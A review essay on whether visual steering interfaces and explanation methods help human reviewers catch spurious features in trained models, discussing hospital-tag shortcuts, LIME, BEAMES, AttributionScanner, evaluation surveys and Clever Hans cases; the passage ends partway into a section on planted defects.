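# Whether visual steering interfaces help human reviewers catch spurious behaviour in learned models

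## Spurious features, explanations and the question of reliable review

A visual steering interface is an interactive display in which a person inspects a trained machine-learning model and changes its behaviour. This reviewer may be a data scientist, a doctor or a volunteer in an experiment. These interfaces belong to visual analytics, which VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines as a field that "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations" so that people can reason about very large datasets. VisMaster lists among the field's goals to "discover the unexpected", and expects that analysts who catch misleading results early will end with better results and "a higher confidence". When analysing a trained model, however, a reviewer may become more confident without having found anything.

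### Features that predict for the wrong reason

Reviewers look mainly for spurious features, which are input cues that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it happens to correlate with one age group, a model can learn to predict age from it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a decision rule a shortcut, meaning one that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change.

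An invented example shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. A hospital tests a model on 1,000 scans, half of them from ill patients. A hospital tag appears on 95% of the ill patients' scans and 5% of the healthy patients'. The model uses only the tag and classifies every tagged scan as coming from an ill patient.

| | Tag on the scan | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (500) | 475, model right | 25, model wrong |
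| Healthy (500) | 25, model wrong | 475, model right |

The model classifies 950 of the 1,000 scans correctly, a score of 95%, without having learned anything about the disease. At a hospital that does not use tags, it labels every patient healthy. If half the patients there are ill, it misses all of them and scores 50%, no better than chance.

Developers keep test scans separate from training scans, but that does not help here because both sets come from the same hospital and carry the same tags. A model that examined the lungs and got 90% right everywhere would score lower on this test than the model that reads the tags. Worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, would expose the tag-reading model, because it gets none of the 50 scans with misleading tags right. But someone has to think of the tag before anyone can split the test by it.

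Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. Position and shape therefore predicted the label equally well, and nothing in the data indicated which one the researchers intended the network to use. A simple neural network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It sorted new pictures with the same layout easily, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the objects.

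*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks under the training distribution, but not under the distribution the model meets in use. Because the definition depends on a difference between the two distributions, testing on the training distribution alone cannot show whether part of the input is spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single agreed definition.

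The tag example has a real counterpart in pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so sorting the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two sources and 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana. Within Mount Sinai and the NIH separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

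To test whether the uneven illness rates were to blame, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because the data included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the score at the original hospitals rose as the model got worse elsewhere, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the model had improved.

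The metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the image was only part of the cue. In the average NIH scan, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, so a reviewer looking for a single source of the cue would have had trouble finding one.

Outside tests would have caught the tag, but they do not catch everything. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore appear in many X-rays with that label. A model that detects the tube may pass at every hospital that treats patients this way and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency patient. Even when a model fails an outside test, the cause remains unclear. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that such tests reveal gaps between subgroups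 without locating the part of the image responsible. This is the best argument for giving reviewers a visual interface.

The problem persists in larger models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites the PathoROB benchmark, which covered 20 pathology foundation models (large pretrained models for tissue images) and 34 medical centres and found persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation. This sensitivity does not establish that the models rely on such variation. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model's internal representation may contain the hospital's identity without the model using it for the diagnosis. The same review adds that a scanner or hospital may correlate with real differences in severity or referral, so forcing a model to ignore it can remove a shortcut,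 useful medical information, or both. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly leave domain experts to judge whether a signal is spurious.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

Most steering interfaces give the reviewer explanations, which here are displays meant to show what a model's output depended on. There are three main families of explanation, and the tag model illustrates each.

A feature attribution scores every part of an input by its contribution to the output. For example, the reviewer sees a chest X-ray with a red glow over the hospital tag in the corner and almost nothing over the lungs. A concept-based explanation scores how much the output depends on concepts that people can name. The reviewer sees a bar chart with short bars for "fluid" and "enlarged heart" and, if someone included the tag among the concepts, a tall bar for "hospital tag". A training-point ranking lists the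 training examples that most influenced an output. The reviewer sees the scan next to the five most influential training scans, all with a tag in the corner.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, showed how an attribution can reveal a spurious feature. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. They applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Among the words with the most weight were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, so a reader could see that something was wrong without training in statistics. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

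Spurious behaviour is harder to catch in images. *Mask of Truth*, a study of neural networks on partly masked medical images, found that a model given photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature in it. A heatmap that highlights the correct region may therefore falsely reassure a reviewer.

The other half of the interface is steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by editing its data, features, settings or explanations. A reviewer who distrusts the tag might crop it out of the training scans or add scans from a hospital without tags. The reviewer might also mark the red glow as wrong and have the model retrained to avoid it. Using people's corrections to a model's explanations to update the model is called explanatory interactive learning. Work on language models often uses "steering" more narrowly, for directly changing a model's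 internal activations. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes human evaluation of such interventions as limited.

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers on visual systems for machine learning from a decade of IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference. Of these papers, 60.3% reported concrete actions that users took inside the system, and 12.5% reported actions outside it, such as writing code. Another 12% only envisaged an action, and 15.2% reported none. When people steered a model under development, they most often adjusted its training settings (39 workflows); they edited data in 20. Much of this steering is therefore tuning for performance, which on the tag hospital's test set would favour reliance on the tag.

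### Trust, reliance and approval

Researchers who evaluate these displays often ask whether people trust the model, using "trust" to cover both trust itself and reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how a person acts on the model's output, for instance how far they move an estimate towards the model's advice. Overreliance means accepting a model or its output when it is wrong.

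Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, show how easily trust and reliance are confused. They compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed a model's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations raised "trust". The other used a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm, and found no effect of explanations on trust. The first experiment measured reliance, so the results need not conflict. An older study they cite found that people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), several other studies show a gap between what people report and what they do, and self-report is still the usual measure.

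Ribeiro and colleagues draw a further distinction that matters more for steering, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor at the first hospital who follows every prediction of the tag model will be right 95% of the time, which looks like sensible reliance, but an official who approves the same model for use across the country has made a serious mistake. An experiment that scores the doctor's choices one scan at a time can produce good results without testing the official's decision.

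*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) frames the difference as a decision problem. In model debugging, the person chooses a whole model, and the payoff is that model's performance on new data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes experiments that fit this form. People either see the outputs and explanations of a model with a known bug and must name the wrong reasons behind its decisions, or see two models with similar test scores and must pick the one without the bug.

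Such experiments are a minority. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations. They list 31 under trust and only 15 under the detection of undesired model behaviour, and some of those 15 concern whether people perceive a system as fair. Much of the remaining evidence is about single predictions. In a typical study, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas had people guess ages with a model's help and found that even faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in the model. This suggests that people may overlook a bad heatmap, but the participants had not been asked to inspect the model for defects, and people given that job may look harder.

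### Where a review can fail

For a review to catch a spurious feature, the display has to show it. The reviewer then has to notice it and judge it spurious, which requires knowing the subject as well as reading the display. Data scientists misuse these displays too. Finally, the correction has to remove the model's dependence on the feature, not just the red patch on the heatmap.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the display shows the defect in 60% of cases. When it does, half of the reviewers notice the defect and recognise it as spurious. When they do, 70% of their corrections work. The chance that the whole review succeeds is

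0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21.

No single figure here is terrible, but together they mean that 79 of every 100 defective models leave the review with the defect in place. A perfect display would raise the share of defective models fixed from 0.21 to only 0.35. As long as half the reviewers miss a defect that the display shows them, no improvement to the display or the retraining can raise that share above 0.5. A second review of the same model would help if its outcome were independent of the first, but the same person looking at the same heatmap will probably miss the same thing.

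The split also affects what an experiment can show. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, observe that researchers have put more work into prototypes than into ways of evaluating them. They argue that tests of a whole system cannot show whether the algorithm, the user's expertise or the interaction between them produced the result. Such a test would produce the 0.21 without showing which step to repair. Testing the steps separately can miss how people and models adapt to each other during use.

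To measure the steps, experimenters need to know the right answer in advance, so they use planted defects, which are faults they put into a model on purpose. They also need blinded reviewers, who have not been told which spurious feature to look for, because reviewers outside the laboratory usually have nobody to tell them. If the experimenter mentions the tag beforehand and every reviewer then spots it, the middle figure rises from 0.5 to 1 and the total doubles to 0.42.

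Whether a reviewer's confidence matches the result is a separate question. Suppose 100 reviewers each try to fix one defective model, and 21 succeed. If all 100 report that they are 90% sure their model is now sound, their hospitals will deploy 79 defective models in the belief that they are probably sound. If they all report 20%, they have caught no more defects, but the hospitals have good reason to order an outside test first. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations to work out what goal a trained agent was pursuing. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, and most of their ratings of the explanations did not correlate with accuracy.

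## How steering interfaces work and what their builders measure

Reviewing a model in a steering interface is a repeated cycle. The model produces outputs, the interface summarises them in tables, charts and pictures, and the reviewer selects some to compare with others. The reviewer then changes the data or the model, and the display updates to show the result. The reviewer decides when the result is satisfactory. *VILOD* (2025), which describes a tool for labelling objects in images, gives the usual account of this cycle, which repeats "until a satisfactory outcome is achieved".

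In one turn of the loop at the hospital with the tag model, the interface might plot the 1,000 scans so that those the model treats alike lie close together. The reviewer selects a dense cluster, opens its scans and sees a tag in every corner. They crop the tags out of the training scans and retrain the model, and the interface redraws the plot. If the cluster has broken up and the model now recognises ill patients who have no tag, the correction probably worked. Another reviewer might never open the cluster, change the learning rate, see accuracy rise from 95% to 95.5% and stop there, having completed the loop with a better score, as the first reviewer did.

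The steering loop can change the reviewer's criteria as well as the model. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe how people who sort data into clusters may revise their criteria after seeing the system's suggestions. This could help a reviewer if a suggestion points to a tag they had not considered. It could also lead them to accept the model's way of grouping patients as sensible. Either way, the reviewer's final judgement is not an independent check on the display.

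### What the reviewer can change

Steering actions alter different things, and some can barely affect a spurious feature. The last column of this table shows how each one applies to the invented hospital.

| Steering by | What the reviewer changes | Likely effect on the tag model |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | How training runs, such as the learning rate or the model's size | Little, because the tag is still the easiest predictor |
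| Features | Which inputs the model may use | Removes the tag if it has its own column in a table, but an X-ray has no such column |
| Samples | Which training examples count, how much, and what they contain | Works if the reviewer crops the tags or favours scans with misleading ones |
| Labels | The answers attached to the training examples | Corrects wrong diagnoses, while the tag goes on predicting the right ones |
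| Explanations | Which parts of the input the model should depend on | Targets the tag directly, if the display shows it |

Steering by explanations is the explanatory interactive learning introduced above. The other four kinds of steering are older and more common, and they require the reviewer to turn the observation "the model is using the tag" into a change to something other than the explanation.

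Of the 36 systems in Xing and colleagues' survey that let people work on labels, 22 displayed neither the true labels nor the model's predictions directly. Someone correcting diagnoses in such a system cannot easily see that the model's mistakes are on ill patients without tags. But people who are shown the predictions may just agree with them, and Xing and colleagues leave open how to balance these two problems.

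### BEAMES and steering through examples

*BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface for people who know their subject but have no training in data science. It handles regression, which means predicting a number. The paper's example is the sale price of houses. The user starts with a batch of 64 models that differ in their learning algorithm and settings. Each model appears as a circle coloured by its error, above a spreadsheet of the houses.

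The user steers mainly through familiar examples. An estate agent, for example, selects houses whose prices they know well and drags a slider to give them more weight. Hovering over a house highlights the models that priced it correctly. The agent can also weight or discard columns of the spreadsheet, and can "like" a model, which makes the system generate more models with the same algorithm and similar settings.

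Behind the sliders is a weighted version of ordinary regression. Each house *i* has a weight *vᵢ* between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5, and each column *j* has a weight *wⱼ*. Training looks for the coefficients *b* that minimise

Σᵢ vᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where ŷᵢ = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ.

Here *yᵢ* is the true price, *ŷᵢ* is the predicted price and *xᵢⱼ* is the entry for that house in column *j*. An error on a house with weight 1 counts twice as much as the same error on a house with weight 0.5, and an error on a house with weight 0 does not count.

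Weights of this kind could in principle fix the tag model. Suppose the hospital's training scans divide in the same way as its test scans, so that the tag status matches the diagnosis in 950 and not in the other 50. The reviewer gives the 50 misleading scans a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.05. The tagged ill patients then have a total weight of 475 × 0.05 = 23.75, against 25 × 1 = 25 for the tagged healthy ones. The tag is then almost useless as a predictor, so the model has to use other features. But the 50 misleading scans carry more than half the total weight, and the model may learn features peculiar to them.

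However, the reviewer must already have noticed the tag to choose those 50 scans. A doctor who picked typical ill patients as the important cases would choose mostly tagged scans and strengthen the shortcut.

In ordinary least-squares regression, lowering a column's slider does not change the model's predictions unless the reviewer removes the column altogether. If the reviewer lowers the column's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, training makes its coefficient five times larger, which cancels the change. A partial reduction matters only when the algorithm penalises large coefficients, as ridge regression does. A reviewer who turns down a suspect column could therefore believe they have corrected the model when its predictions are the same as before.

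Das and colleagues evaluated BEAMES with a story about an invented estate agent, Amy. She loads data on more than 750 houses, with 36 columns, and finds that a model with a low overall error misprices most of the houses she knows. She raises the weight of those houses and of columns such as the number of bedrooms. The new models fit the training data almost perfectly, and some price seven of her eight chosen houses correctly. They do worse on the held-out test houses, and predict a price of 141,345 for one that sold for 99,322. Amy adjusts more columns, discards a few training houses that she considers irrelevant, combines several models and looks at the test houses again. This time the predictions are close, and she is satisfied with them.

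By then Amy has used the test houses to guide her changes, so she can no longer use them to estimate how well the model will do on new houses. Das and colleagues acknowledge this danger of overfitting and say that the interface has no explicit protection against it. The story also includes no comparison with the result of letting a program choose among the 64 models. Das and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions on important examples can increase a user's trust. That trust would be misplaced if the model relied on a spurious feature. For example, a doctor who checked the tag model against 20 well-remembered patients would, on average, see it get 19 right.

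### How AttributionScanner finds a suspicious group

Images, unlike spreadsheets, have no labelled columns, so developers who want to know where an image model goes wrong usually rely on metadata, such as a note of what each picture contains. Metadata is expensive to collect and leaves out anything nobody noticed. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) instead groups images by what the model seems to use in them.

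The model they review is a convolutional neural network, the standard kind for images at the time. Such a network divides a picture into a coarse grid and computes a list of numbers for each cell, describing what is there. GradCAM, a widely used feature attribution method, then gives every cell a weight for its contribution to the output, and the system scales these weights so that they add up to 1. If *Fᵢⱼ* is the list of numbers for a cell and *Wᵢⱼ* is its weight, the summary of the whole picture is the weighted average

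F_W = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ.

Two X-rays might show very different lungs but the same hospital tag. If the model relies on the tag, GradCAM might give the tag's cell a weight of 0.9 and the rest of the image 0.1, so both summaries consist mostly of the tag and are nearly identical. If the model relies on the lungs, the summaries differ as much as the lungs do. Scans on which the model used the tag therefore end up close together, even though nobody has labelled the tags. This works only to the extent that GradCAM's weights reflect what the model relied on.

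The system next flattens the summaries onto a two-dimensional map and cuts the map into groups, which Xuan and colleagues call slices. It adds groups until the pictures in each are alike enough for their summaries to reach an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the group's centre, where 1 means that two summaries point in the same direction. The two case studies used 50 and 46 groups.

Each of the 50 groups can contain thousands of pictures, so the system synthesises one picture per group to show what its members share, which saves the reviewer from opening them all. It starts from the average of the original photographs and adjusts the pixels until the network's response to them resembles the group's average summary. It then fits the picture into the group's outline on the map, turning the map into a mosaic of tiles. In a model that classifies hair colour, a sound group may produce a tile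 full of grey hair, while a suspicious one may produce a tile with no hair.

A table beside the mosaic lists each group's accuracy and the model's average confidence. High accuracy with an odd-looking tile suggests that the model is using a shortcut that happens to work on this data, while low accuracy with a sensible-looking tile suggests that the labels are wrong. The reviewer can check either suspicion by opening the group and looking at individual pictures with their heatmaps.

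The reviewer double-clicks a group's tile to mark it as "core" or "spurious", with a note such as "Spurious: backgrounds". One mark is enough for the system to estimate a spuriousness score between 0 and 1 for every other group. The system repeatedly moves the score of each unmarked point on the map towards the scores of its neighbours, while holding marked points near their original values. The reviewer checks the estimates and exports the groups with high scores. The system then adds random noise to the regions that GradCAM highlighted in those pictures and retrains the model on the result.

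This spreading saves work, but it assumes that nearby groups on the map share the same problem and that sound groups lie far from spurious ones. Xuan and colleagues note that these assumptions can fail when a model has many classes. Pictures of huskies and king penguins may lie far apart even if the model uses the right features for both. A wrong estimate matters more than an ordinary software error because the reviewer sees it before deciding where to look.

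### What Xuan and colleagues measured

The first case study used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and a model that classified hair as grey or not grey with 98.03% accuracy. The reviewers noticed a region of the mosaic that showed no hair. When they opened the groups there, the heatmaps highlighted mouths and eyes. The model was right every time in these groups, so a table of accuracies would not have led the reviewers to them. They also found a group with 72.41% accuracy in which the model seemed to use the background, and some photographs wrongly labelled as showing grey hair. Anyone can confirm a wrong label by looking at the photograph, but concluding that the model uses the mouth requires trusting the heatmap.

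The second case study used Waterbirds, an artificial dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The reviewers found several groups in which the model classified the bird by its background. However, they already knew that the model probably had this bias and were asked to proceed as if they did not. Knowing about the bias makes a tile full of water easier to interpret.

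Xuan and colleagues then retrained both models and tested them with noise over different parts of the pictures. A model that depends on the right features should perform well with noise over the spurious regions and badly with noise over the core ones, such as the bird. In the table, "marked" means they corrected only the groups that reviewers had marked, and "spread" means they also used the estimated scores.

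| Accuracy (%) | Original | Marked | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ordinary pictures | 98.03 | 98.03 | 98.08 |
| Hair colour, noise on spurious regions | 97.21 | 98.02 | 98.16 |
| Hair colour, noise on core regions | 97.62 | 96.93 | 96.02 |
| Birds, ordinary pictures | 85.74 | 89.57 | 90.41 |
| Birds, noise on spurious regions | 82.99 | 86.41 | 87.41 |
| Birds, noise on core regions | 82.83 | 79.82 | 77.90 |

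The original bird model did about equally well whether the noise covered the spurious regions or the core ones. After the fuller correction, it did 9.5 percentage points better with noise on the spurious regions than on the core ones. The hair model shifted the same way, but by less, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that marking groups can change what a model depends on, and that a reviewer who watches only the overall score may not notice.

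The table does not show how much of the shortcut remains, because noise makes a bird harder to recognise without erasing it. The 77.90% in the last row could therefore reflect a blurred bird as well as a clear background. Worst-group accuracy would have been a more direct test, since Waterbirds records the background of every image, but Xuan and colleagues did not report it. They published heatmaps that highlight hair and birds for the retrained models, but they made these with GradCAM, which they also used to choose where to add noise, so the heatmaps are not independent confirmation.

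In the human evaluation, ten machine-learning experts used the system while thinking aloud and then filled in a questionnaire. None of them was an author or had seen the system before, which is better than usual in this field. Eight strongly agreed that it helps to validate models. Two were neutral or somewhat doubtful about whether the synthesised pictures could be understood on their own. Xuan and colleagues write that all ten "expressed strong confidence in the insights provided".

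The case studies describe what "ML experts" found, but not how many of the ten found the mouth problem, how many marked a valid group as spurious, or how they would have done with plain heatmaps. In the earlier invented calculation, a review succeeded with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7. The case studies show that the display can reveal a defect, and the retraining results bear on the last figure. Nobody measured the middle figure, the share of reviewers who notice and recognise what the display shows them, so there is nothing to compare the experts' strong confidence with.

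### Ten years of reported actions

AttributionScanner is unusual in following a correction through to a changed model. Xing and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on similar systems from 2016 to 2025 and found that about 60% reported concrete actions inside the system, while just over a quarter reported none or only envisaged one. The share reporting concrete actions has grown over the decade, to roughly 65% in papers from 2022 onwards.

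Of the 184 papers, 118 are about developing models rather than using them after deployment. Xing and colleagues counted each route from display to action in these papers as a workflow. The displays drew on model evaluation results in 95 workflows, data preparation in 33, training in 27 and training set-up in 25. Apart from adjusting training settings, the most common actions were changing features (28 workflows) and selecting samples (25).

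Xing and colleagues conclude that the field supports diagnosing symptoms more than treating their causes. With spurious features, for example, the link between the tag and the diagnosis is in the hospital's data before anyone trains a model, and a simple chart of the training scans could show it if somebody had recorded the tags. Most of these interfaces are used after training, when the model's reliance on that link looks like good performance. Only about 15 papers describe a way to save and manage successive versions of a model. Without one, a reviewer who has made six changes will struggle to tell which of them removed the shortcut, or whether a later one brought it back.

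The survey's abstract claims "unequivocal evidence showing the merits" of visual analytics in machine learning. The coding was careful. Two people independently coded 41 of the papers and agreed on 94.21% of their decisions. But the coding covered the kinds of model, view, interaction and action described in each paper. It did not include how many defects the models had, how many of them users caught, or how often users changed something that was already right.

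Suppose ten reviewers try each of two interfaces on the tag model. With the first, nine remove the tag. With the second, one removes it and the other nine adjust the learning rate. If the builders of each interface write up one successful session, both papers appear in the survey as examples of concrete action. The builders also choose which sessions to write up, and they have little reason to pick one in which the user found nothing.

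Xing and colleagues also support their claim with an argument from information theory. A summary statistic such as overall accuracy reduces the data to a single number and discards nearly everything else. A chart takes about as much effort to read but discards less, so it gives the reviewer a better idea of what to change. The hair model fits this argument, since its 98.03% accuracy did not reveal the mouths in the mosaic. The argument gives a reason to expect that pictures can help, but the survey did not test it. The survey shows that people often act through these interfaces, but it did not measure whether their actions were right, so "unequivocal" is too strong a word for this evidence.

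### One success and the average reviewer

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, had already examined this gap between claims and evidence. From 414 candidate papers on visualisation for machine learning, they selected 52 that emphasised human expertise. All 52 relied on case studies, which describe how an expert or an imagined user analysed a model. About two thirds also reported users' opinions, but only 8 measured how well users performed.

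Only 27 of the 52 papers reported that someone took an action as a result of using the system. In 15 of those, an expert took the action, and in the other 12 the authors did so while working through their own examples. Only 19 papers described or quantified how an action affected the model or the process of building it.

Subramonyam and Hullman's main objection is that a successful case study is only an existence proof, showing that at least one person, on at least one occasion, got something useful out of the tool. To show that the tool improves models on average, researchers need many more cases and a baseline of what the same experts would have done without it. For example, a radiologist without the interface might notice the hospital tags within a minute by scrolling through 50 training scans, and the discovery could not then be credited to the interface.

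They also worry that builders fit their tools to the examples in their papers. Many of the papers used the same few public datasets, including ImageNet (nine papers) and the MNIST handwritten digits (six). A builder who knows what is wrong with a dataset can keep adjusting the display until it shows the problem, then report that as a success. Waterbirds carries the same risk because its makers built a background problem into it. Authors rarely say how many examples they tried before finding one that worked, and some asked experts who had helped design a system to judge it.

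These habits persist in newer work. *RAGExplorer* (2026) presents an interface for diagnosing systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Four experts evaluated it, including two who had taken part in the study that shaped its design. The researchers spent 15 minutes introducing the system with a live demonstration of every view, then 30 minutes guiding the experts through the paper's two case studies while encouraging them to explore and think aloud. A questionnaire and an interview followed. Such a session can show that a view is confusing, but not whether the experts would have found the problems by themselves, because the case studies led them to problems that the researchers had already found.

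The pattern extends beyond tools for machine learning. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, counted the evaluation methods in 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies and 32% interviews, while fewer than 7% used experiments. Preliminary figures for later years look similar.

Zhang's explanation for this is that an experiment needs people to do the same task under the same conditions, but reviewers work in different ways. One compares whole models, another goes feature by feature, and neither knows in advance how many comparisons will be enough. If the experimenters let everyone work in their own way, differences between people may hide the effect of the interface. If they impose one method, some reviewers will be unfamiliar with it and may be unable to finish.

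Case studies also have some advantages over scores. An expert who thinks aloud can explain why they dismissed a tile, so the builder learns what to fix. Case studies can also turn up unexpected defects, such as the mislabelled faces in CelebA, whereas a test with planted defects usually counts only the planted ones. Subramonyam and Hullman consider case studies reasonable in a young field that is still finding out what is possible, but they object when authors go on to claim that a system improves models in general. They ask authors to report a model's performance before and after the changes, where users failed or became confused, and how long it took to find the published examples. None of this requires a controlled experiment, and reporting where users failed would begin to supply the missing count of reviewers who did not find the defect.

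Zhang's compromise is to run experiments on a system's core tools rather than the whole system. For AttributionScanner, that could mean giving people either the mosaic or a plain table and asking them which groups depend on the background. Boukhelifa and colleagues' warning still applies, because testing one view leaves out how reviewers and models influence each other over several rounds. But the test would measure the step on which there is the least evidence.

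A test like that would also have to record what the reviewers know about the display. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 47 university students questions about scatterplots produced by two methods that reduce complex data to two dimensions, much as AttributionScanner does for its map. Students who understood the methods better also tended to interpret the plots more accurately. This correlation does not prove that teaching the methods would help, but it makes a display harder to judge, because a reviewer who misses a suspicious group may have been shown a poor mosaic or may not know what distance on the map means.

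The ten experts who approved of AttributionScanner all worked in machine learning and had experience with image models. A radiologist would be quicker to see that a hospital tag has no medical meaning, but might find the map harder to read. Of the 52 papers Subramonyam and Hullman examined, only five involved both machine-learning experts and subject experts in working out what a system needed to do.

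## Whether explanations reveal a defect nobody suspects

Much of the case for using explanations to find defects rests on two classifiers, one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and one that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still presents both as popular examples. They are different kinds of evidence, because researchers created the wolf classifier's defect on purpose, whereas the horse classifier's defect went unnoticed until a heatmap showed it.

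### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

Ribeiro and colleagues trained the wolf classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing the same photographs with explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

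The students got no hint about snow, so this counts as a success with blinded reviewers. However, no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so part of the change may come from extra time and repeated questions. The two mistakes also made the role of snow easy to spot, and few reviewers of real models start with ten examples that show the defect so clearly.

In another of their experiments, people without machine-learning expertise compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with a version trained without many of the misleading words. The original did better on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). When shown explanations, participants were good at picking the version that worked better on the websites. Their task was easier than that of most reviewers, who have only one model and no cleaner version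 to compare it with.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public photograph collection. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the facial expressions of his questioners.

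Four years later, the same group returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the model's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Nobody had planted this defect, so explanations can reveal problems that reviewers don't already suspect.

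Yet the same researchers then missed a second defect. Their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. They inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem, and found it only with SpRAy, a method that computes a heatmap for every picture and groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

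Heatmap experts who already knew about the horse tag still overlooked a visible defect in their own model. We cannot tell from published discoveries how often experts miss such defects.

### Planting a defect and proving that the model uses it

When researchers plant a defect in a model, they can count how often it is missed. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. The model trained on these images classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with. Heatmaps from every method they tested emphasised the background.

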